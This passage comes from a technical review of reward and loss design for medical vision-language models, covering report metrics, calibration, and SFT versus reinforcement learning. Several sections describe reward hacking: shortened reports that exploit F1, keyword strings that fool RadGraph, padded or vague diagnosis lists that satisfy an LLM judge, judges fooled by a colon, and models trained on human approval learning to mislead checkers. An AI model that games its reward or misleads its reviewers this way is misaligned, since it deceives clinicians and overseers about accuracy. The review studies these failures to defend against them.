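| RadGraph F1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Rewarding RadGraph F1 raised that score by only 1.1 points, while each of the other three rewards raised it by at least 4.9 points. Rewarding RadGraph F1 also lowered all the other scores and cut the reports to less than half their length. Macro-averaged CheXbert F1 fell to 18.4%, below the 20.4% that the general Qwen3-VL model scored before any training on chest X-rays.

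The formula for F1 suggests why short reports can pay. If a report contains n items, the reference contains r, and m of them match, then F1 = 2m/(n + r). Adding an item that has a probability p of matching raises the expected score only if

(m + p)/(n + r + 1) > m/(n + r), which means p > F1/2

If stock phrases already bring a report's F1 to 0.6, an extra statement has to match more than 30% of the time to be worth including. A description of an uncommon finding may well match less often than that, so leaving it out raises the reward. This would explain the drop in macro F1, though Gundersen and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

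The RadGraph F1 scores in the table give partial credit. The reward was a stricter version of the metric, so it may have risen by more than 1.1 points. Delbrouck and colleagues had found that a stricter RadGraph reward produced worse reports.

One remedy is a reward that combines several metrics. In RadCliQ, for example, leaving out a disease lowers the CheXbert part even if it helps the RadGraph part. UniRG-CXR did better with a combined reward than with a single metric. But BERTScore and GLEU each worked well alone for RadVLM, so combining metrics isn't always necessary.

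### Strings of keywords and the case for BLEU

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) identifies another weakness in RadGraph F1. Its reference report describes clear lungs, a normal heart and intact bones, with no effusion or pneumonia. A readable report with the same findings in slightly different words scores 0.500, while a string that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no" scores 0.750. RadGraph extracts clinical terms and the relations between them, and it can extract both from text that no doctor could use. BLEU ranks the two correctly, with 0.167 for the report and 0.029 for the string.

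Guo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with each metric as the reward. They scored the diagnoses with CheXpert's labelling software, which uses the same 14 categories as CheXbert. The results on MIMIC-CXR are percentages.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 52.6 | 43.1 | 47.4 |
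| RadGraph F1 as reward | 12.3 | 52.9 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| BLEU-4 as reward | 14.3 | 56.9 | 45.5 | 50.6 |

The BLEU-4 reward, which measures only wording, improved the diagnostic labels more than the clinical reward did. It also raised RadGraph F1 from 22.0% to 24.6%. A clinical metric is therefore not always the better reward for improving clinical accuracy.

Every score in the table rose slightly, so the RadGraph reward did not turn this model's reports into strings of keywords. The example shows a flaw in the metric that training could exploit but did not exploit here. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model may have helped, with a weight between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with 0.01 for RadVLM. The two experiments also differ in other ways. For example, a classifier supplied likely diseases in the prompt for REVA-PO.

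BLEU's success is surprising because it agreed only weakly with radiologists in the RadEvalExpert comparison. The agreement was weak even among reports on the same scan, which are the only reports GRPO compares with each other. Guo and colleagues sampled four reports for each of 2,130 scans and compared BLEU-4 with CheXpert F1. The two metrics agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report scored above or below the average for its scan. They gave the same report the highest score for 61.9% of scans, compared with the 25% expected from random choice if there were no ties.

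Matching four-word sequences also forces the model to write phrases a radiologist would write. But BLEU penalises correct paraphrases, as cross-entropy does. All the scores in the table compare the output with the same reference reports, which favours a model trained to copy their phrasing.

With CheXpert F1 as the reward, training collapsed early every time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to large score differences within each group, which they say make the gradients noisy. But GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, so large differences alone would not make the updates larger. Lu and colleagues trained successfully on the similar CheXbert F1, with eight reports per group instead of four.

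### Keeping the model near its starting point

The penalty for drifting is a general defence, because strings of keywords are very unlikely under a model that has learned to write reports. When Guo and colleagues removed it, the average reward fell towards zero early in training, and CheXpert F1 ended at 46.3%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

If the penalty is measured from a fixed starting model, it grows as the model improves and moves away from that starting point, until the penalty dominates training. Some developers therefore update the comparison model as a moving average of the current one. Guo and colleagues warn that the comparison model then acquires any bad behaviour the current model learns, after which the penalty no longer corrects it.

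They instead reset both models every three epochs to the saved version with the best validation score. Without the resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps, and CheXpert F1 was 48.1% instead of 50.6%. Choosing the version by validation score protects against reward hacking only if that score differs from the reward. Their validation score consists mostly of wording metrics, including BLEU-4 itself, and RadGraph F1 has a weight of only 0.1, so a model that had learned to exploit BLEU-4 could still have been selected.

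### Longer reports and extra boxes

GREEN has the opposite weakness to the strict RadGraph reward. A report with two matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.5. If the model adds three routine statements that the reference also contains, such as "no pneumothorax", the score rises to 5/7, or 0.71, although both errors remain.

*CheXalign* used length-controlled GREEN to measure this effect on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. The table shows the MIMIC-CXR results, in percent, when GREEN selected the better reports for training.

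| Training | GREEN | Length-controlled GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| None (CheXagent) | 24.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO | 32.5 | 26.3 |
| DPO with length control | 32.0 | 28.8 |
| ORPO | 32.2 | 27.5 |
| KTO | 32.8 | 29.3 |

As on CheXpert Plus, plain DPO raised the length-controlled score less than it raised ordinary GREEN. Adding length control to training closed this gap while barely lowering ordinary GREEN.

Another remedy is to keep some cross-entropy in the loss, as ORPO does. It trains on the better report with cross-entropy and adds a term that makes the worse report relatively less likely. Its length-controlled score was higher than plain DPO's but lower than length-controlled DPO's. ORPO also doesn't use a starting model for comparison, so the cross-entropy term may not be what helped. KTO, which learns from single reports marked good or bad instead of pairs, did best without a cross-entropy term.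 In principle, cross-entropy protects against strings of keywords because it keeps the reference's sentences likely, but it also pushes the model back towards one particular wording.

Length also complicates the use of GREEN as a held-out metric, one that developers leave out of the reward and use to check the result. Gundersen and colleagues used it this way for RadVLM and detected the failure of the RadGraph reward, but they caution that the slightly higher GREEN scores after training on BERTScore and GLEU may partly reflect longer reports.

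In object detection, Shen and colleagues found that a model trained on mean average precision drew too many boxes. Average precision is calculated by going down the ranked list of boxes and, each time another object is found, recording the fraction of boxes so far that are correct. If an image has two objects and the first two boxes are correct, the score is already perfect, and six wrong boxes further down the list don't lower it.

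This is why Shen and colleagues reduce the reward when the model draws more boxes than the reference contains. They report that the penalty improved detection. With the penalty, the model also began to reason about whether an object was present before drawing a box.

### Answers that convince the judge

When no formula can score an answer, developers often use another language model to judge it. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, did this for pathology cases described in text. A 7-billion-parameter model listed up to ten possible diagnoses, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked whether the correct one was among them.

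The model exploited the reward in two ways. It added rare diseases to the list in every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. It also named broad categories, which the judge accepted because they fit many diseases.

The shape of the reward affected the length of the list. When any list containing the right diagnosis earned 1 point, the model listed 9.6 diagnoses on average, close to the limit. Hua and colleagues then used a reward that depends on the correct diagnosis's position i in a list of n:

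R = exp(−i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−j/τ), with j running from 1 to n

With τ at 1.5, a correct first choice earns 0.56 in a list of three and 0.49 in a list of ten. With τ set to 1.5 when test results were available and 0.8 when they weren't, the average list shrank to 7.4 diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in 64.8% of cases, up from 62.4%, and the final diagnosis after further tests was right in 38.2%, up from 31.4%.

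Hua and colleagues also subtract 0.3 points for an impossible or vague diagnosis. The judge treats an answer as vague if it fits most of the diseases on a list of those that resemble the correct one. Only 384 of the 959 training cases had such a list, and the researchers didn't test the penalty separately.

One of the published examples suggests that the problem persisted. For an eyelid tumour that was a Kaposi sarcoma, eight of the trained model's ten suggestions began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma". The first is too broad to be useful, and the second is contradictory because lipomas are benign. The list did not include Kaposi sarcoma, although the model reached that diagnosis after receiving further test results.

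Hua and colleagues tested the model with three judges that were not used in its training. This guards against a model that has learned to score well with only one judge, but the judges' results differed considerably. On the English cases, they found the correct diagnosis in 56.4% to 68.8% of the lists, depending on the judge. A human expert who reviewed 50 English and Chinese cases found it in 68%. Using a smaller judge during training would have nearly halved the cost of judging, but it miscounted and misjudged too often.

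Some judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges often marked a single colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", as correct. Training the judge to reject such openings made it much more robust.

Models can exploit human approval too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on rewards meant to reflect human judgement, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. If radiologists approve reports without time to study the scans, training a model on their approval could reinforce the same behaviour.

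### Confident guesses

Even an error-free judge can leave a model overconfident. A right-or-wrong reward, like the plain-probability loss but unlike cross-entropy, pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1. The penalty for drifting barely changes this. Suppose that, among scans the model can't tell apart, 80% show no drusen, so "no drusen" earns an expected reward of 0.8 and "multiple drusen" earns 0.2. Under the formula for optimal probabilities that underlies DPO, a β of 0.04 would let the odds in favour of "no drusen" grow from 4:1 to about 13 million:1. The greedy output would stay the same, but a hospital could no longer use the model's probabilities to pick out uncertain reports for closer review.

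A model can also state its confidence as part of its answer, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Such a reward also favours guessing over abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks do.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

R = c − (q − c)²

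Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right. When p is 0.8, the model earns 0.64 on average if it states a confidence of 0.8, and 0.60 if it states a confidence of 1.

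The Brier score suits this purpose because it is bounded. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Adding the Brier score to that reward reduced the gap to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy. On datasets outside the training data, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward improved it. These tests used text-only questions with one answer each. A radiology report would need a separate confidence for each finding and a reliable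 way to check each one.

### Testing the metric with answers that ignore the input

Developers can find some flaws before training by scoring answers that require no skill. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) did this for 34 tasks on surgical and clinical videos. One task is to identify when, if ever, a gallbladder operation meets each criterion of the Critical View of Safety, a checkpoint that surgeons should reach before they cut. Most of the test videos never meet most of the criteria, so always answering "never met" scored 66.4 on the standard metric, higher than every trained model.

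The replacement metric averages two accuracies, one for criteria that the surgeon met and one for criteria the surgeon never met. A model that always gives the same answer now scores 50, because it is right on every criterion in one group and wrong on every criterion in the other.

Questions about when an event happens had a similar flaw. The event does not occur in about 30% of them, and answering "none" to those earns full credit. When Gao and colleagues cut whole recordings into windows of fixed length, most windows contained no event. Answering "none" every time then scored 70.6, while trained models scored 78 to 79. The benchmark now reports separately whether a model detects an event and how well it locates it.

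They also used the revised benchmark's scoring as the reward for reinforcement learning, and say that the shortcuts they removed therefore get no reward. That seems too strong for questions about timing. The reward is still each answer's F1 score, so answering "none" presumably still gets the full reward whenever the event is absent.

Still, on the fixed-length windows, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at detecting events was 5.5 points higher than that of a model with only supervised training, and its F1 for locating them was 8.1 points higher. The model therefore did not simply answer "none" more often. Gao and colleagues also changed how the model receives video frames and added new training questions, so these gains don't show how much the better metrics contributed.

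## When is the loss the obstacle, and when is it something else?

Even training with a good measure of correctness can't fix every wrong answer. A VLM that writes "multiple drusen" for a healthy eye may do so for any of three reasons. Its image encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for healthy and diseased retinas. The encoder may capture the difference, but the language model may never have learned which appearance goes with the word "drusen". Or the model may have learned both the difference and the word for it, and still give "multiple" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4.

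A new loss on the output mainly helps when the model can already produce the right answer but gives a wrong one a higher probability. If the encoder turns two scans into the same vectors, the language model cannot tell them apart whatever the loss, so the developer must train or replace the encoder. If the model lacks knowledge, it needs examples that link an appearance to its name. It can already learn from these with cross-entropy, and reweighting their tokens adds no new facts. Training with a reward can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes, such as a "no" that it produces with a probability of 0.4.

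### Twelve tasks with medical images

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, tried to separate these causes using MedMNIST, a collection of twelve medical image classification tasks. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with OctoMed and QoQ-Med, two medical models of the same family. OctoMed was trained with supervised fine-tuning on a large medical dataset, and QoQ-Med with reinforcement learning.

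To test each encoder, they froze it and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of the encoder's outputs. A high probe score shows that the encoder captures the evidence. They then posed the same task to the whole model as a multiple-choice question and used greedy decoding. The table gives accuracy in percent. The test sets contain equal numbers of each class, so guessing would score 100 divided by the number of classes.

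| Task | Guessing | Probe, base model | Probe, OctoMed | Answers, base model | Answers, OctoMed | Answers, QoQ-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 50 | 81 | 85 | 55 | 79 | 70 |
| Chest X-rays | – | 13 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Pneumonia | 50 | 93 | 93 | 51 | 86 | 62 |
| Organs, axial view | 9 | 85 | 89 | 14 | 19 | 11 |
| Organs, coronal view | 9 | 79 | 84 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Organs, sagittal view | 9 | 66 | 71 | 13 | 19 | 11 |
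| Blood cells | 13 | 96 | 96 | 13 | 76 | 14 |
| Colon tissue | 11 | 89 | 93 | 26 | 65 | 34 |
| Kidney cells | 13 | 48 | 52 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 65 | 67 | 34 | 52 | 27 |
| Retinal OCT scans | 25 | 84 | 91 | 33 | 83 | 29 |
| Retinal disease grades | 20 | 44 | 52 | 20 | 22 | 21 |

Blood cells are the clearest case of missing knowledge. The base model did no better than guessing, although the probe could identify 96% of the cells from its encoder's output. OctoMed had the same probe score but answered 76% correctly, so its fine-tuning must have taught the model to name what the encoder already captured. On retinal OCT scans, accuracy rose from 33% to 83%, and the encoder also improved. Cross-entropy evidently did not prevent these gains.

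For kidney cells, the encoder is more likely to be the bottleneck. The probe reached only 48%, while MedViT-V2, a model built for medical image classification, reached 72%. On the axial organ scans, by contrast, OctoMed's probe scored 89%, but its answers were right only 19% of the time, possibly because its training data contained few questions of this kind. The chest X-ray scores are hard to interpret because one X-ray can show several diseases.

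A probe learns from labelled images of the task it is tested on, while the VLMs answered without such training. The gap between the probe's results and the VLMs' answers therefore doesn't show whether the VLMs lack the knowledge or choose poorly among answers they know. OctoMed and QoQ-Med also learned from different data, so OctoMed's lead doesn't show that cross-entropy is better than reinforcement learning.

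### Can the model already produce the right answer?

Jeddi and colleagues measured this with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. They drew up to 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. Pass@K was often far higher than greedy accuracy, which they take as evidence of ability that greedy decoding doesn't bring out. OctoMed scored higher than the base model on both measures, while QoQ-Med often had a lower Pass@K.

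Multiple-choice questions make this evidence weaker than it looks. With C options, 16 random guesses include the right one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/C)^16

Sixteen uniform random guesses would include the correct answer 88% of the time for the eight types of blood cell and 99% of the time for the four classes of OCT scan. A high Pass@16 may therefore reflect varied guesses instead of knowledge. A low Pass@16 is more informative, because it means the model keeps repeating the same wrong answers.

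They also ran reinforcement learning themselves, starting from both the base model and OctoMed. They trained separate models on axial organ scans, colon tissue and OCT scans, using a version of GRPO. Accuracy rose on the training task, but the starting Pass@16 limited the gain. Training on axial organ scans often helped with the coronal and sagittal views too, but helped less with pneumonia. Training on one kind of imaging barely changed accuracy on another. Pass@16 fell more often when training started from the base model. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do.

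These runs had no cross-entropy baseline trained on the same images. Yang and colleagues make that comparison on eight of the MedMNIST tasks, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. In their largest setting, average accuracy rose from 21.3% to 46.1% with SFT and to 57.2% with GRPO. On blood cells, SFT and GRPO did about equally well, raising accuracy from 12.3% to 60.0% and 58.6% respectively.

A model that starts by guessing can still learn from rewards if the list of possible answers is short. With eight equally likely options, a group of eight guesses contains at least one right answer 66% of the time. Free-text reports have no such list, so a group of generated reports may never mention a rare finding.

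Part of GRPO's lead over SFT may not reflect better recognition. On breast ultrasound, the untrained model scored 26.9% and every GRPO version in the largest setting scored 73.1%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one of the two answers to always giving the other. Without this task, the average lead shrinks from 11 points to 8.

### A rule for the next stage of training

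Jeddi and colleagues turn their findings into a decision rule. The developer chooses a target reliability τ, then measures Pass@K and greedy accuracy on a small validation set.

- If Pass@K is below τ, the developer adds examples close to the task and uses SFT to raise it.
- If Pass@K is at least τ, the developer uses reinforcement learning to raise greedy accuracy, and checks that Pass@K does not collapse.

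If the target is 80%, a model with a Pass@16 of 60% would need more SFT. One with a Pass@16 of 95% and an accuracy of 50% would be ready for reinforcement learning. For multiple-choice questions, τ should also be well above the Pass@K of random guessing. Otherwise, the rule could select a model for reinforcement learning when it is only guessing. The distinction resembles the model-capability continuum of Li and colleagues, which matches the loss to what the model learned in pretraining.

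Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual questions. They had a 3-billion-parameter model answer each training question 16 times and kept the questions it got right one to six times. This reduced their image dataset from 176,948 questions to 115,456.

To test the rule, Jeddi and colleagues trained OctoMed with GRPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, balanced across imaging types. Average accuracy on six medical benchmarks was 56.5% for the base model, 62.2% for OctoMed and 64.9% after GRPO. The 2.7-point gain from GRPO is modest, and five of the benchmarks seem to have had only 200 questions each, since all their scores are multiples of half a point. They also didn't try SFT on the same 8,000 questions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the right next step.

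### The same loss with different data

SFT improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B in OctoMed, but it made the same model worse in experiments by Huang and colleagues. When they trained the model to reproduce reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for text-only medical questions, its average accuracy on the same six benchmarks fell from 53.5% to 43.8%. Training on reasoning that GPT-4o had written for questions with images lowered it less, to 50.7%.

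The two groups' scores aren't directly comparable, but with the same starting model and the same kind of loss, one SFT dataset raised accuracy by about 6 points and another lowered it by about 10. Huang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning from a text-only model is a poor fit for a VLM. Their reinforcement learning, which used the questions without the written reasoning, gave 54.9% with text and 53.7% with images. It avoided the drop in accuracy but improved little on the original model.

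### When the task changes after training

Some experiments do show a weakness in SFT itself when the test differs from the training data. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 VLM to follow the required format, then compared further SFT with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that equals 24 using the numbers on four pictured cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to use directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test.

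| Task under the new rule | At the start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games solved (%) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation steps correct (%) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall to 2.5% probably means the model kept using the compass directions from its reference answers even when the prompt called for others. A model that always writes reports for one hospital may never face such a change. Reinforcement learning also let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker, so the loss was not the only difference between the two methods. Chu and colleagues still needed SFT first, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

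Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on less artificial changes in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 3,000 examples per task, using eight A800 GPUs, and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | SFT, familiar | GRPO, familiar | SFT, unfamiliar | GRPO, unfamiliar |
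|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | 75.2 | 88.3 | 52.3 | 64.2 |
| Classifying objects | 50.2 | 62.9 | 77.2 | 94.7 |
| Maths with pictures | 73.5 | 78.8 | 30.8 | 74.1 |

GRPO outperformed SFT throughout, with its largest lead on unfamiliar maths problems. Training on yes-or-no questions first, then multiple choice, then open answers added another 2 to 4 points. But GRPO's learning rate was 20 times SFT's, which may explain some of the difference. Deng and colleagues also give two scores for the original model on unfamiliar maths, 40.8% and 17.8%, so it is unclear whether SFT made the model better or worse at it.

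These results are compatible with the MedMNIST findings. Pretraining covers everyday objects and school maths well, so a reward can strengthen skills that also work on a new dataset. But rewards for classifying organs can't teach a model to name types of colon tissue.

### Domain knowledge through rewards

Developers with few labelled examples may still know general facts about their images. For example, a satellite picture of a harbour still shows a harbour when rotated. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, first put this fact in the prompt. Accuracy on one satellite dataset hardly changed, going from 8.91% to 8.89%.

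They then built the fact into reinforcement learning. The model processes both the original image and a rotated copy, and a KL penalty discourages it from giving the two different answer probabilities. Training also reduces an answer's advantage when the two sets of probabilities disagree:

A′ = (1 − D) · A

Here A is GRPO's usual advantage and D measures the disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. An advantage of 1.2 becomes 0.9 if D is 0.25. For medical images, Cao and colleagues used symmetry instead of rotation. The table gives average accuracy in percent with eight labelled images per class.

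| Images | Before training | SFT | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, six datasets | 16.0 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 32.3 |
| Medical, five datasets | 20.7 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

On the satellite dataset, simply adding transformed images to the SFT data did not help, as accuracy went from 21.8% to 21.6%. The full method reached 28.8%, so it makes better use of the rule than adding images does. Training took only two to four A100 GPUs, but the accuracy is still too low for practical use.

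The rule also has to hold for the images. In one of the medical datasets, the model has to distinguish the left kidney from the right, and a mirror image of one can look like the other. Requiring the same answer for an image and its mirror image would then train the model to make a mistake.

Prompts can help if the model also trains with them. Yang and colleagues added descriptions of what each class looks like and checked them with medical professionals. Average accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 57.2% to 60.9% with GRPO and from 46.1% to 52.9% with SFT. These prompts describe how to recognise each class, which is more specific than saying that orientation doesn't matter.

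Writing whole reports requires more knowledge than choosing from a list. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 5,400 chest X-rays with reports. GRPO alone raised BLEU-1, the share of matching words, only from 0.116 to 0.118, while SFT of all the weights raised it to 0.340. But SFT also reduced the model's score on MME, a test of general visual skills, from 2,333 to 1,623.

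Their own method gives the model the beginning of the reference report and rewards it for completing the rest. At first only the stop token is missing, but the given part then shrinks until the model writes the whole report. The method reached a BLEU-1 of 0.334 and an MME score of 2,321, although each step took 56% longer than with GRPO. The report scores all measure similarity to reference text, so they don't show whether the findings became more accurate.

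GRPO failed here, but in the RadVLM experiments it produced large gains on Qwen3-VL without SFT. Those experiments used a newer model and rewarded small improvements. Yan and colleagues describe a reward of 1 for reports above a similarity threshold and −1 for all others. If plain GRPO also used this reward, every report in a group could fall below the threshold. They would then all get −1, and the model would have nothing to learn from. A poor result with GRPO can therefore come from the reward as well as from missing knowledge.

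### When the encoder misses the evidence

Cross-entropy can also improve an encoder if developers use it to train the encoder. In *Decoupling Vision and Language*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a VLM that replaces each image vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of 16,384 vectors. They trained only the encoder, so that it would choose more useful entries. Their loss combines cross-entropy on the answers with two other terms, one that keeps the vectors close to the codebook and one that matches images to descriptions.

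Average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 55.1% to 68.6%. Accuracy on plant diseases rose from 43.8% to 77.3%, but accuracy on science questions, which depend more on reasoning, rose only from 65.6% to 68.7%. In a comparable VLM without a codebook, training only the encoder raised the average from 59.9% to 61.8%. Wu and colleagues argue that the language model in such a VLM has to readjust whenever the encoder's output changes.

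Leaving the language model unchanged also preserved its other skills. After LoRA training on short answers, the VLM without a codebook identified 94% of cars but almost never explained its answer when asked to. The codebook method identified 93% and gave explanations in 42% of cases. It needed 10.7 GB of memory when a small language model supplied the training signal, compared with 27.7 GB for LoRA on the larger model.

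Changing the training task may improve perception too. Yang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO to draw boxes around skin lesions, without giving it any diagnoses. Its diagnostic accuracy rose by 35 points, compared with 23 when they trained on the diagnoses directly.

General models also fail on many visual questions that people can solve. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 such questions, the best of eight models reached 65.6% even with three tries per question. That score alone doesn't show how many of the mistakes come from the encoder.

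Models do better on some skills. *FlowBench* (2026) found GPT-6 Astra more accurate than people in every category of spatial questions about real scenes, but people outperformed every untuned model on simulated scenes. Neither benchmark shows whether an encoder captures small drusen. A linear probe on a few hundred labelled scans would be a more direct check.

### Choosing a method

If the encoder captures the evidence, the choice of method depends largely on what the developer has available for training. The figures in the table come from experiments with different models and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the resources each method needs. The GPU-hours for SFT and DPO come from one comparison of text models.

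| What is available | What to try | Data used in experiments | Compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers only | SFT with cross-entropy, on examples close to the task | Reports on 330 scans, turned into 71,165 question-answer pairs (RetinaVLM) | 11 GPU-hours | Errors or unsuitable reasoning in the references |
| Known decisive terms | SFT with more weight on those terms | 1,000 reports per dataset (DIVE); about 9,000 to 915,000 question-answer pairs (Weers and colleagues) | About the same as SFT for the weights alone | Penalising correct paraphrases and reporting too many findings |
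| A numerical scale | Cross-entropy plus a distance penalty, or a graded reward | Larger gains with 1,000 examples than with 100,000 (Chung and colleagues) | About 1% more time to compute the loss (Number Token Loss) | Distances that don't match the harm of a mistake |
| A reliable automatic check | SFT until Pass@K is well above guessing, then GRPO | 8,000 questions (Jeddi and colleagues); 27,500 charts (Ma and colleagues) | 576 GPU-hours for the charts, after SFT | Gaps in the check, and right answers that the model never samples |
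| Expert comparisons | DPO, with pairs that differ mainly in the finding or the image | 10,000 pairs (Wang and colleagues) | 33 GPU-hours, plus the experts' time | Learning the preference from the text without using the image |
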